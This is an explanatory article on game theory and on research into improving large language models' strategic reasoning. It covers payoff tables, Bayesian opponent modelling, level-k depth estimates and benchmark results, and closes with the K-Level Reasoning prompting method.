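# Methods from game theory and related fields for improving language models' strategic decisions

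## Games, beliefs and best responses

Game theory is the mathematical study of strategic settings, in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Price negotiations, auctions and poker are examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly take part in such settings, and since about 2023 researchers have tried to improve the models' choices with methods from game theory, behavioural economics, psychology and machine learning. Some of these methods are just a carefully worded prompt. Others connect the model to an outside program that does the mathematics, and still others retrain the model on many games.

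Much of the practical interest comes from commerce. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) notes that shoppers can already hand over searching and comparing to OpenAI's Operator (now ChatGPT's agent mode) and Amazon's Rufus, and that sellers have similar tools for dealing with customers. An AI agent here is a language model with authority to act, for instance by posting or accepting an offer. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let such agents trade real belongings for 69 of its employees. Its model, Claude, first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price, and their answers became each agent's private instructions. Nobody intervened once trading began. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

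One of them concerned a bike. The buyer's agent had advertised for any bike at all and mentioned a budget of up to $100. The seller's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike at $75. The buyer's agent pointed to the tyres and the latch and bid $55, the seller's agent proposed $65, and they had a deal. (In a parallel run a smaller Claude model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.)

Whether $65 was a good counter-offer depends on how likely the buyer was to accept it. Suppose the owner would rather keep the bike than take less than $40, and a refused counter-offer ends the talks. Accepting $55 then earns $15 over the minimum. Asking for $65 earns $25 if the buyer agrees and nothing otherwise, so it is the better move only if the buyer agrees with a probability above 15/25, or 60%. The public $100 suggests the seller could ask for more than $55, but the advertisement promised that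 price for "the right ride", and a bike with a bad latch may not have qualified.

### Three small games

Game theorists call the two sides players. A strategy is a player's complete plan for what to do in each situation they could face, and a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. The expected payoff of a choice is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given the other players' choices. If a seller can take $55 or ask for $65, asking is the best response to a buyer who would agree four times in five, but not to one who would agree half the time.

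Sometimes a player's best choice does not depend on predicting what the other player will do. The famous example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried out on two colleagues in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners in separate cells. A trade can have the same structure. Suppose the two owners have agreed on a price and must now post the bike and the cash, each without knowing whether the other will. Each can cooperate by sending their item or defect by keeping it. In each cell of the table, Row's payoff comes first.

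| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the other players do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that players need to know only their own payoffs to see this. Column can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. A game in which each player's own best choice leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would is called a social dilemma.

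When the game is repeated, prediction matters again. Flood and Dresher's colleagues played the game a hundred times and did not defect in every round. John Nash, who read a draft of the report, objected that this was little evidence of what is rational in a single round, because players who will meet again can punish or reward each other's earlier moves, which makes repeated play a different game.

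The central idea of the field is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In the table above, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* describes an equilibrium as a state in which each player's action is optimal given their beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are correct. So when play is out of equilibrium, at least one player either has wrong beliefs about the others or has chosen an action that isn't optimal given those beliefs.

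A game can have several equilibria. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose separately whether to hunt a stag, which they can only catch together, or a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Row hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Let *q* be the probability Row assigns to Column hunting stag. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 4*q* for Row, and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so Row should hunt stag only if *q* is above 3/4. Two sensible hunters who are each 70% sure that the other will hunt stag will therefore both hunt hare. A full list of the equilibria would not have helped them, because neither would know which one the other had in mind.

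Matching pennies has the opposite problem. Each player shows one side of a coin. Row wins if the sides match, and Column wins if they differ.

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Whichever cell the players land in, the loser would rather have switched, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. What remains is a mixed strategy, one that picks among actions with set probabilities. Let *q* now be the probability that Column shows heads:

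- Row expects *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 from heads, and 1 − 2*q* from tails.
- Row is willing to mix only if the two are equal, so *q* = 1/2; the same sum done for Column gives Row 1/2 as well.

The slightly odd feature of this derivation is that Column's probabilities come out of Row's payoffs. Column has to mix in just the way that leaves Row nothing to aim at. (The same method finds a third equilibrium in the stag hunt, where each hunter goes for the stag with probability 3/4.)

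Exploitability is how much a strategy can lose to an opponent who has adapted to it. Someone who shows heads 60% of the time loses 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round to an opponent who has noticed. An even mix breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who always shows heads. Row could win 1 per round from that opponent by always showing heads, but would lose 1 per round if the opponent switched to tails. Anyone who builds a poker or bargaining agent has to decide how much exploitability to accept in exchange for such gains.

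### Opponents whose aims are hidden

The tables show everyone's payoffs, but hagglers don't see each other's. A game has incomplete information when a player doesn't know something that matters, such as what the others want. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, give a clear example using 100 real products, from electronics to houses. Both agents see the retail price, but only the seller's agent knows the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent knows the budget. They call the game zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. This is true of where the price falls between cost and budget, but not of whether a deal happens, since both sides lose when talks collapse over a price that each could have accepted.

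The standard way to handle hidden facts is to sort opponents into types, give each type a probability, and revise the probabilities as the opponent acts. Bayes' rule says how:

P(type given action) = P(action given type) × P(type) ÷ P(action)

In the bike example, suppose (with invented numbers) that 40% of buyers badly need a bike and would agree to $65 with probability 0.9, while the other 60% are bargain hunters who would agree with probability 0.3. A seller who knows only this expects agreement with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. That is below the 60% threshold, so the seller should take the $55. Now suppose that 60% of needy buyers open with a bid as high as $55, but only 20% of bargain hunters do. The probability that a buyer who opened at $55 is needy is (0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.24 ÷ 0.36, or two thirds. This raises the probability of agreement to 0.7, which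 is above the threshold, so the seller should ask for $65.

The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to know how often each sort of buyer opens high, and Bayes' rule does not supply those frequencies. They have to come from an opponent model, an explicit prediction of how a particular other player behaves. The other player may also anticipate the seller's inference. A shrewd buyer will realise that a high opening bid reveals need and will bid low, and a shrewd seller will allow for that.

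### How many steps ahead

A guessing game shows where this kind of regress leads. Every player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to 0.8 times the average wins. Players who give no thought to the others might name anything, so their average is about 50. The best answer against them is 0.8 × 50 = 40. The best answer against players who name 40 is 32, and the next step gives 25.6. After *n* steps the answer is 50 × 0.8ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0. Everyone naming 0 is the only equilibrium. The average cannot be above the highest number named, so if that number is more than 0, 0.8 times the average is below it, and whoever named it would have had a better chance with a lower number. In versions where the range starts at 1, the guesses end at 1.

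Level-k reasoning turns this ladder into a model of players. Level 0 does not anticipate anyone, and each higher level responds to the level just below. (A related model, the cognitive hierarchy, has each player respond to a mixture of all the lower levels.)

Real people do not reason many steps ahead in this game. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran it in groups of 15 to 18 with fractions of 1/2, 2/3 and 4/3. In the first round with 2/3, the average guess was about 37, which put the winning target at about 25. Nobody guessed 0, and a player who had solved for the equilibrium and guessed it would have lost to one who took two steps from 50 and stopped at 22. So a low guess does not prove deep reasoning, and a middling guess may come from a player who could reason much further but correctly predicted that the others would not. With only two players and a fraction of 2/3, the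 lower guess always wins, so guessing 0 can never hurt and players do not need to predict each other's guesses.

Nagel's groups played four rounds. When the target was 4/3 of the average, guesses rose, and by the third round most players chose 100, which is an equilibrium in that version. When the target was 1/2 or 2/3 of the average, the median guess fell from round to round. In the 2/3 groups, the median started between 28 and 35 and ended between 3 and 10. These players had mostly lowered their starting point rather than learned to think further ahead. When Nagel measured each guess from the previous round's average, the most common depth of reasoning was still about two steps.

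Level-k models describe how many steps of reasoning another player takes, but leave out most of what that player thinks. Psychologists call the broader ability to work out what others know, believe and want, and to use it to predict them, theory of mind. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who showed a chimpanzee named Sarah films of a man struggling to reach bananas and had her pick the photograph of the solution, which she did in 21 of 24 trials. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because assuming them yields predictions. They conceded that this first experiment could not rule out simpler explanations, such as familiarity with the scenes. The usual test for children is about false belief. Sally hides an object and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Children start to get this right at around four,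 according to *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*; younger ones tend to name the place where the object really is. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* attributes the younger children's failure to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of setting aside what one knows oneself. Beliefs can also nest, as in Premack and Woodruff's example, "Mary knows that John thinks he will win". They believed that about four such layers were enough to make humans uncomfortable. Bargaining requires the same skill as the Sally story, since the seller's agent knows the owner's minimum price and has to predict a buyer who does not.

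### A language model as a player

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *LLM as a Mastermind*, gathered the early work on language models in such settings under the name "strategic reasoning", which they define as the ability to anticipate and influence what others do, whether in competition or cooperation. They also describe how a model fits into the formal description of a game. A system message, the standing instruction at the top of the prompt, sets the model's role and goal. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the buyer's prompt gave the product details and the budget, set the goal of the lowest possible price, forbade deals above budget and advised against revealing the budget. The model's moves are pieces of text. In a debate any text is a valid move, but in poker or an auction a program has to turn the text into a legal move. Zhu and colleagues needed a second model to extract the current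 price from the conversation and judge whether the buyer had accepted. The player's information is the conversation so far plus its private instructions. Its task is the usual one of choosing the strategy with the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs about the others.

A language model doesn't necessarily work that way. Its basic training is to predict the next piece of text, and it can produce a plausible counter-offer without forming any estimate of the buyer. The simplest remedy is chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the usual baselines in experiments with games. Developers train reasoning models to work through a long chain of thought before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for one. Developers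 can also build a scaffold around a model, using prompts, memory, code or extra model calls that don't change its weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. A scaffold that leads the model through a fixed sequence of reasoning steps is called a workflow. Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The model plays, a program scores the result, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. In self-play, the model's opponent is a copy or past version of itself.

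In April 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, Zhang and colleagues doubted that general-purpose models would master strategic reasoning just by getting larger. They sorted the methods for improving it into four families: better prompts, added modules (such as memory), theory of mind, and further training. They acknowledge that the families overlap, since most theory-of-mind methods are prompts.

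Methods can be grouped by which part of the decision they improve. Some help the model predict what others will do, for example through a prompt about what the buyer knows or a running record of the buyer's past bids. Others help it calculate a reply, either by giving it a procedure to follow or by using a solver, a conventional program that computes an equilibrium once someone has described the game formally. A third group changes the model's weights through training. For the folding bike, the first group would improve the estimate of the probability that the buyer would pay $65, and the second would ensure that the model compares that estimate correctly with the 60% threshold. The third would produce a model that has been through enough sales to make a good counter-offer without spelling out either step.

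## How strategic skill is measured and what models do unaided

A method's benefit is how much better a model plays with it than without it. Researchers measure play by counting wins or points, comparing the model's choices with an equilibrium, working out how much an opponent adapted to the model could win from it, or estimating how many steps of reasoning its choices imply. A model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

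### Wins and points

A win rate can be calculated without any theory, but it depends on the opponents. To put models that have never played each other on one scale, researchers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a single strength and predicts results from the difference between two players' strengths. On the Elo scale used in chess, a player rated *D* points higher should win with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), so a player with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of games.

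Pooling different games into one rating can mislead. *GAMEBENCH* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) rated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in nine lesser-known board, card and party games, alongside a human baseline and a program that moved at random. Unaided GPT-4 rated below the random program (−0.89 against −0.50), mostly because it lost every match in one game. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its rating to 0.16, still far below the human baseline of 1.76. The researchers thought that the one game had lowered GPT-4's rating more than it should have. The same game may also account for a good part of the apparent gain from step-by-step prompting.

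Counting points instead of wins does not remove the dependence on opponents. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, constructed a game in which the better reasoner earns less. These payoffs reproduce their figures:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | −8, −8 | 5, 0 |
| Row plays B | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Row chooses by tossing a coin, and Column knows it. Column would average (−8 + 5) ÷ 2 = −1.5 from A and (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5 from B, so Column plays B. Row then averages (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3. Column has predicted Row's strategy perfectly and chosen the best response, yet earns a sixth of what Row does. Giving every model the same scripted opponents makes comparisons between models fairer, but the results then hold only for those opponents.

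### Equilibrium and exploitability

Comparing a model's choices with a Nash equilibrium gives a score that doesn't depend on its opponents. This comparison makes most sense in two-player zero-sum games, where equilibrium play guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. In other games it can penalise good play. The equilibrium guess of 0 would have lost in Nagel's experiment, and in the stag hunt a player who knows both equilibria still has to guess which one the other hunter expects.

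The distance from equilibrium can also be large when the mistake is trivial. Suppose option A pays $10 and option B pays $10.01, whatever the other player does. The only equilibrium choice is B, so a model that always chooses A is as far from equilibrium as possible, yet it loses only one cent. If the two payoffs were swapped, the same model would be playing the equilibrium exactly. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) show formally that a small change in the payoffs can greatly change the equilibrium a solver returns but only slightly changes exploitability. They also object that earlier tests used famous games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, whose solutions appear thousands of times in training data, so a model could pass by recalling the answer.

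Measuring exploitability takes more work. The researcher needs the model's probabilities for every decision it might face, which means asking it the same question many times, and must then compute the best response to those probabilities. This is easy in matching pennies but takes a great deal of computation in poker. A simpler but weaker test is to have the model play against an equilibrium strategy and see whether it loses. In matching pennies, a player who always shows heads would pass this test. Low exploitability also does not show that a player can profit from a weak opponent. An even mix of heads and tails, for example, cannot be exploited but only breaks even on average against any opponent.

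### How sharply choices follow payoffs

Real players make mistakes, and they usually make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. The quantal response model builds this in. The probability of an action *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(λ × U(*a*)) ÷ the sum of exp(λ × U(*b*)) over all available actions *b*

where U is the expected payoff and λ (lambda) says how strongly payoffs drive the choice. Take the folding bike again, with a buyer who would agree to $65 with probability 0.7. Accepting $55 earns the seller $15 over the minimum price, and asking for $65 earns 0.7 × $25 = $17.50 on average. With λ = 0 the seller asks for $65 half the time, like a coin toss. With λ = 0.5 the seller asks 78% of the time, with λ = 1 it is 92%, and as λ grows further the seller almost never makes the mistake. In a quantal response equilibrium, all players choose this way and correctly expect the others to do so.

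Researchers estimate λ by finding the value that makes the observed choices most likely. Within one game, λ describes how closely those choices follow the payoffs the researchers calculated. It does not show why a model deviates from them, and values from different games are hard to compare because λ depends on the scale of the payoffs. For example, counting the seller's payoffs in cents would make λ one hundredth as large for the same behaviour. Language models also pick their words using a formula of the same form, with a "temperature" setting that controls randomness, so a fitted λ reflects both the model's judgement and that setting.

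Researchers may also assume the wrong payoffs for a player. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, fitted λ to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the models cooperated in about 90% of valid moves. For six of the seven models, the estimate was practically 0, the value for random play. The payoff formula used in the fit mostly favoured defection, and no positive λ can describe a player who consistently prefers the lower-scoring action. Such a player may value cooperation or expect the other side to retaliate later, but the estimate doesn't distinguish either motive from random play.

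### Standard models, reasoning models and people

The fourth measure, depth of reasoning, compares a model's choices with those a player at each level of the level-k model would make. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, applied it to three standard models and three reasoning models. They asked each model for 100 independent answers per condition, as if testing 100 people, and compared the answers with human data from earlier experiments.

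They used three games:

- In the first, 11 players guess 2/3 of the average. Variants changed the fraction to 1/2 or 4/3, or cut the group to two players.
- In the second, two players with different ranges and targets each try to match a multiple of the other's guess. For example, one may choose from 100 to 900 and aims for 0.5 times the other's number, while the other may choose from 100 to 500 and aims for 1.5 times the first player's.
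- In the third, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. Level 0 asks for the safe 20, level 1 for 19, level 2 for 18, and so on.

The table gives their estimates of τ (tau), the average number of reasoning steps in the cognitive hierarchy model.

| | 2/3 of average | 4/3 of average | 2/3, two players | Different targets | Money request |
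|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | 0.87 | – | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 0.95 | 7.09 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.33 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

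The dashes mark two models that Kader and Lee left out because the models almost always failed a preliminary question about the best reply to a stated guess.

No reasoning model does worse than the standard model from the same company. The two-player column is the clearest evidence, because the lower guess always wins there, so deeper reasoning is better play. With 11 players, a high τ may only mean that a model overestimated the others. The individual numbers are less reliable than the comparisons. The 0.00 for people in the first column comes from Nagel's data, but Nagel found a typical depth of about two steps in the same data. The confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 4's 4.00 runs from 0 to 4.23.

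The reasoning models' advantage also disappears in unexpected cases. When the fraction was changed to 4/3, which requires stepping up from 50 instead of down, every model except o1-preview scored 0. Kader and Lee suspect that the training data contain mostly the downward version. With feedback over ten rounds, all the models except Gemini 1.5 got to 100 or close to it. People stayed ahead in the money request game, typically asking for 18 or 17, while most models asked for 19 or 20 or chose without any clear pattern. Although all the models had correctly answered which number beats a given number, they did not anticipate that the other player would work this out too.

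Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, combined the two approaches in one model, in which players reason to different depths and deeper reasoners also choose higher-paying actions more consistently. They tested 22 language models in 13 small games, 30 times each. The reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 took most of the first places, which agrees with Kader and Lee. But these models' estimated scores varied widely from game to game. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.08 in the basic competitive game and 3.55 in the basic cooperation game, while o1 scored 4.74 in the competitive game and 0.14 in the basic game of mixed motives.

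A score of 0.14 may reflect deliberate cooperation rather than shallow thinking. Jia and colleagues' example of a mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where every level from 1 upwards defects, so a model that chooses to cooperate gets a low estimate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which includes games against scripted opponents, reports that models from different companies and generations are similarly rational when competing but differ on cooperation.

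Jia and colleagues also tested the simplest method, a prompt to reason step by step. Claude 3 Opus's level rose from 1.13 to 4.26 in the basic competitive game but fell from 3.62 to 1.49 in a signalling game, where one player sends a message to influence the other. GPT-4o's level fell from 1.54 to 0.51 in the competitive game. Across all the games, the prompt tended to help where the starting level was low. In another game, for which there was human data, 17 of the model set-ups scored above people.

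In CHBench, Liu and colleagues had six models from 2024, none of them a reasoning model, play 15 small games for 30 rounds. They estimated lower average depths, between about 0.4 and 1.25. The points the models earned changed with the opponent but the depth estimates barely did, which supports depth as a steadier measure than payoff. Showing the models the record of earlier rounds raised the estimate for all six. Letting them consult an "advisor", a second copy of the same model, lowered it for five of the six, perhaps because the advisors encouraged cooperation. The low starting estimates may come partly from the instructions to answer with only a number, which ruled out written reasoning. A method that lets the model write before choosing would therefore have an easy advantage in this set-up.

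### Games that can tell depths apart

All these estimates assume that different depths of reasoning lead to different choices. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) show in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that this assumption often fails. Suppose two players divide a pool of items, and both get nothing if their demands overlap. Level 0 demands some bundle. Level 1 best responds by demanding everything else, and level 2 best responds to level 1 by demanding the original bundle. Level 2 therefore behaves exactly like level 0, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

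Zhang and Sarkar require a different action for each depth of reasoning up to some limit. They adapted three older games to fit and invented a fourth, in which five players sit in a ring and each names a number from 1 to 20. Players receive their number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's, or plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. Level 0 names 20, the highest guaranteed payoff. If both neighbours name 20, naming 17 earns 17 + 10 = 27, so level 1 names 17. Levels 2 and 3 name 14 and 11 for the same reason. If both neighbours name 11, naming 8 earns 8 + 10 = 18, but naming 18 earns 18 + 3 = 21, so level 4 names 18. The full sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, then 20 again. Because of the jumps, a model can't get the right answer by subtracting 3 each time.

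Four models from 2026 were tested at depths 1 to 10. The prompt either described how deeply the opponent reasons or gave 30 of the opponent's past moves, with some noise, from which the model had to infer the depth. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct choices, first with the description and then with the past moves at the lowest noise level.

| | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand game | Ring game |
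|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

With a description of the opponent, three of the models are right most of the time, even at depths that no experiment has found in ordinary people. Sonnet's lower scores understate its reasoning, because its written steps were nearly all correct best responses, but beyond depth 4 it usually stopped one step early. Around that depth, the prompts switch from describing the opponent in words to giving its level as a number, and Sonnet did better in two of the games when it saw no description. It may have mistaken the opponent's level for the level it should play.

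Inferring the opponent from past moves was much harder. In the all-pay auction, where even losers pay their bids, most answers were one level off. In the Nash demand game, where two players claim shares of a fixed total, hardly any were close. All four models were right more often when their reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected of them (for example, 21% versus 10% for DeepSeek). This correlation may not be causal, since models may mention the opponent's expectations more often in the easier games.

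### When the score measures the software

Pechon-Elkins and Chun's audit shows that a measure of strategic skill can be wrong before anyone applies theory to it. They ran 1,855 games between seven models in February 2026 and published a first analysis in March. They later checked that analysis against the raw transcripts and withdrew much of it.

The main problem was a limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) per answer. Some reasoning models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software filled in a move without warning. In a bluffing game, the software supplied 99.5% of the moves for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 86% for GPT-5-mini. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the substitute move was to defect, so Kimi K2 beat its cooperative opponents while mostly returning no answer, and it was praised in the first version for its "strategic defection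 timing". In an auction the substitute was the equilibrium bid, so a model that returned nothing appeared to play perfectly. Wins over opponents that were not answering also inflated other models' ratings, by 43 to 176 points in the bluffing game.

The bluffing game also had the wrong target. Each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. Catching a bluff earns 4 points and challenging an honest claim loses 2. A challenger who thinks a claim is a bluff with probability *p* expects 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) points, which is zero at *p* = 1/3, so in equilibrium a third of the challengeable claims at each level are bluffs. In the equilibrium the researchers computed, players holding a 1 or a 2 always bluff and the others never do, so a third of all players bluff, but two thirds of those holding 3 or less do.

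The first version measured how often players with 3 or less bluffed and compared that rate with a target of 0.34. The rate in the models' real answers ended at about 0.52, but the recorded average also included substitute moves, which were never bluffs and lowered it. The recorded rate gradually fell to 0.344, which made it look as if the models were learning the equilibrium.

Wording strongly affected one of the two models tested. GPT-4o-mini bluffed with low numbers 8% of the time when the prompt presented the game as a story about claims and challenges, and 65% to 67% of the time when it gave the same rules in a formal or minimal style. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59% of the time with every wording. The first version had wrongly reported that the new wording stopped bluffing altogether, because missing data had been turned into zeros. The cause of the difference is unclear, since each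 condition had only ten games and only the story version used the word "bluff". But any method that works through a prompt also changes the wording, so crediting the method requires a control prompt of similar style and length that leaves out the strategic idea. Experiments should also report how many answers were valid and give both sides the same amount of room for reasoning, because a workflow that spreads its reasoning over several calls could win just by managing to return an answer.

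### The models of late 2026

The broadest current comparison comes from Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rates 39 models from four companies over 147,015 matches in ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a team word-association game. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356) and GPT-6 Astra (313). OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, has 165. By the Elo formula, Gemini 4 Carbon should beat Fable 5.2 about 60% of the time and o3 about 82%.

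These ratings rank the models only against one another, with no human player or equilibrium strategy as a fixed reference. They also hide differences between games. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating (247 and 243), but Opus won most of their board games and Sol won at poker by 118 matches to 82. The rating counts each negotiation as a win, a draw or a loss, so an agent that earned slightly more than its partner from a poor deal would count as the winner, even though a seller cares about the price.

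*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods et al., 2026) addresses the problem of recalled answers by testing models on new, program-generated card games with betting, hidden cards and several phases. Twelve models played 50 of these games in April, May and September 2026. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats so that neither had a positional advantage. GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips per game above the twelve-model average, but its lead over the next three models is within the margin of error. The open model Llama 3.3 70B came last, at 2.56 chips per game below the average. In 27 games for which the researchers could compute an equilibrium, the leading models played about evenly against the equilibrium strategy, and the weaker ones lost to it.

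Without any added method, the best models now play unfamiliar small games at about equilibrium level. The gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips over all 50 games and 5.6 in the eight hardest, and it grew most where a good move depends on what happens in later phases. Part of this increase comes from higher stakes, and adjusting for them reduces it from 70% to 35%. When Shadarevian and colleagues let models play against fixed programs, models that were shown the program's strategy gained about 0.7 chips per game. In the main tournament, where models met an unknown opponent for a single deal, reasoning about the opponent did not yet improve results.

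Many methods from 2023 and 2024 tried to make a model consider the other player's reasoning or to help it find a best response. GPT-4 had a lot of room to improve at both. A reasoning model already does much of this in small games with clear rules, so gains measured on GPT-4 need to be measured again on reasoning models before anyone relies on them. Reasoning models have more room to improve at planning through games with many phases and at working out an opponent's type from a few moves, which Zhang and Sarkar's models mostly failed to do in two of four games.

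## Reasoning a fixed number of steps ahead

Level-k reasoning began as a description of how people play games, but it can also be used to choose a move. A player picks a level, works out what the other players would do one level below it, and responds to that. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to language models. It calls the model separately for each player at each level, instead of asking it to imagine several levels in one answer.

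### How the recursion works

Suppose Alex is one of five players in the guessing game, where the number closest to 0.8 times the average wins, and the program runs at depth 2.

1. For each of the four opponents, the program opens a fresh session and gives the model the rules, the current round and that opponent's past choices. The model answers with the number it would choose in that position.
2. The program opens one more session for Alex, passes on the four predictions as the forecast of "another game expert", and asks for Alex's number.

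In an example from the paper, the predictions for the first round are 50, 57, 45 and 55. Their average is 51.75, and 0.8 times that is 41.4, so the model recommends 41 or 42. At depth 3, the program makes each of the four predictions in the same two stages. To predict Bob's choice, for instance, it first predicts the choices of Bob's four opponents, including Alex.

Zhang and colleagues count from 1, and their depth 1 is a single call without any predictions. Economists would call this level 0 if the model just names a number, and level 1 if it assumes that the others average 50 and answers 40. GPT-4 did the latter in another of the paper's examples, when the prompt told it to think step by step. So depth 2 in this method can be anything from level 1 to level 2 in the economists' sense.

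The number of calls grows quickly. With *n* players, a decision at depth *k* needs one final call plus a full depth *k* − 1 decision for each of the *n* − 1 opponents:

C(*k*) = 1 + (*n* − 1) × C(*k* − 1), with C(1) = 1

For five players this gives 5 calls at depth 2, 21 at depth 3 and 85 at depth 4. With only two players, depth *k* takes just *k* calls. Some of the work in larger groups is repetition, because the depth-1 question about a given player is the same no matter whose viewpoint the program is simulating. A program that stored its answers would need 10 calls at depth 3 instead of 21. (Methods based on repeated simulated play avoid the growth by repeating one shallow step many times.)

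### Results with GPT-4

Zhang and colleagues tested seven methods in every pairing, with one player using one method and all its opponents using another. The methods were K-Level Reasoning at depth 2, a plain prompt, chain of thought, a prompt describing the model as a game expert, a prediction prompt, and two forms of self-criticism, Reflexion and Self-Refine. The prediction prompt has the model predict its opponents' choices and then make its own in a single answer. In Reflexion, the model summarises the lessons of each round after it ends. In Self-Refine, a second call criticises the model's draft before the model gives its final answer.

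The guessing game ran for ten rounds. In the second game, an auction, five residents of a town in drought bid each day for enough water for one of them. The highest bidder gets it, but if there is a tie, the water is wasted. Everyone starts with 8 health points. The winner gains 2, and the others lose 1 point on their first day without water, 2 on the second, and so on. A player who never wins is out on day 4, and the game ends after day 10, so scores fall between about 4 and 10. In the third game, two agents who value peppers, cherries and strawberries differently divide them, and whoever gets more value from the deal wins.

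| | Guessing game (share of rounds won) | Auction (rounds survived) | Negotiation (% won) | Tokens per guessing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.16 | 6.51 | 39.0 | 14,900 |
| Chain of thought | 0.42 | 7.44 | 54.4 | 25,100 |
| "Game expert" prompt | 0.41 | 7.59 | 37.9 | 19,300 |
| Reflexion | 0.24 | 4.82 | 52.2 | 40,700 |
| Self-Refine | 0.37 | 7.73 | 53.7 | 152,400 |
| Prediction prompt | 0.40 | 6.17 | 53.8 | 32,100 |
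| K-Level Reasoning, depth 2 | 0.65 | 9.01 | 59.1 | 124,900 |

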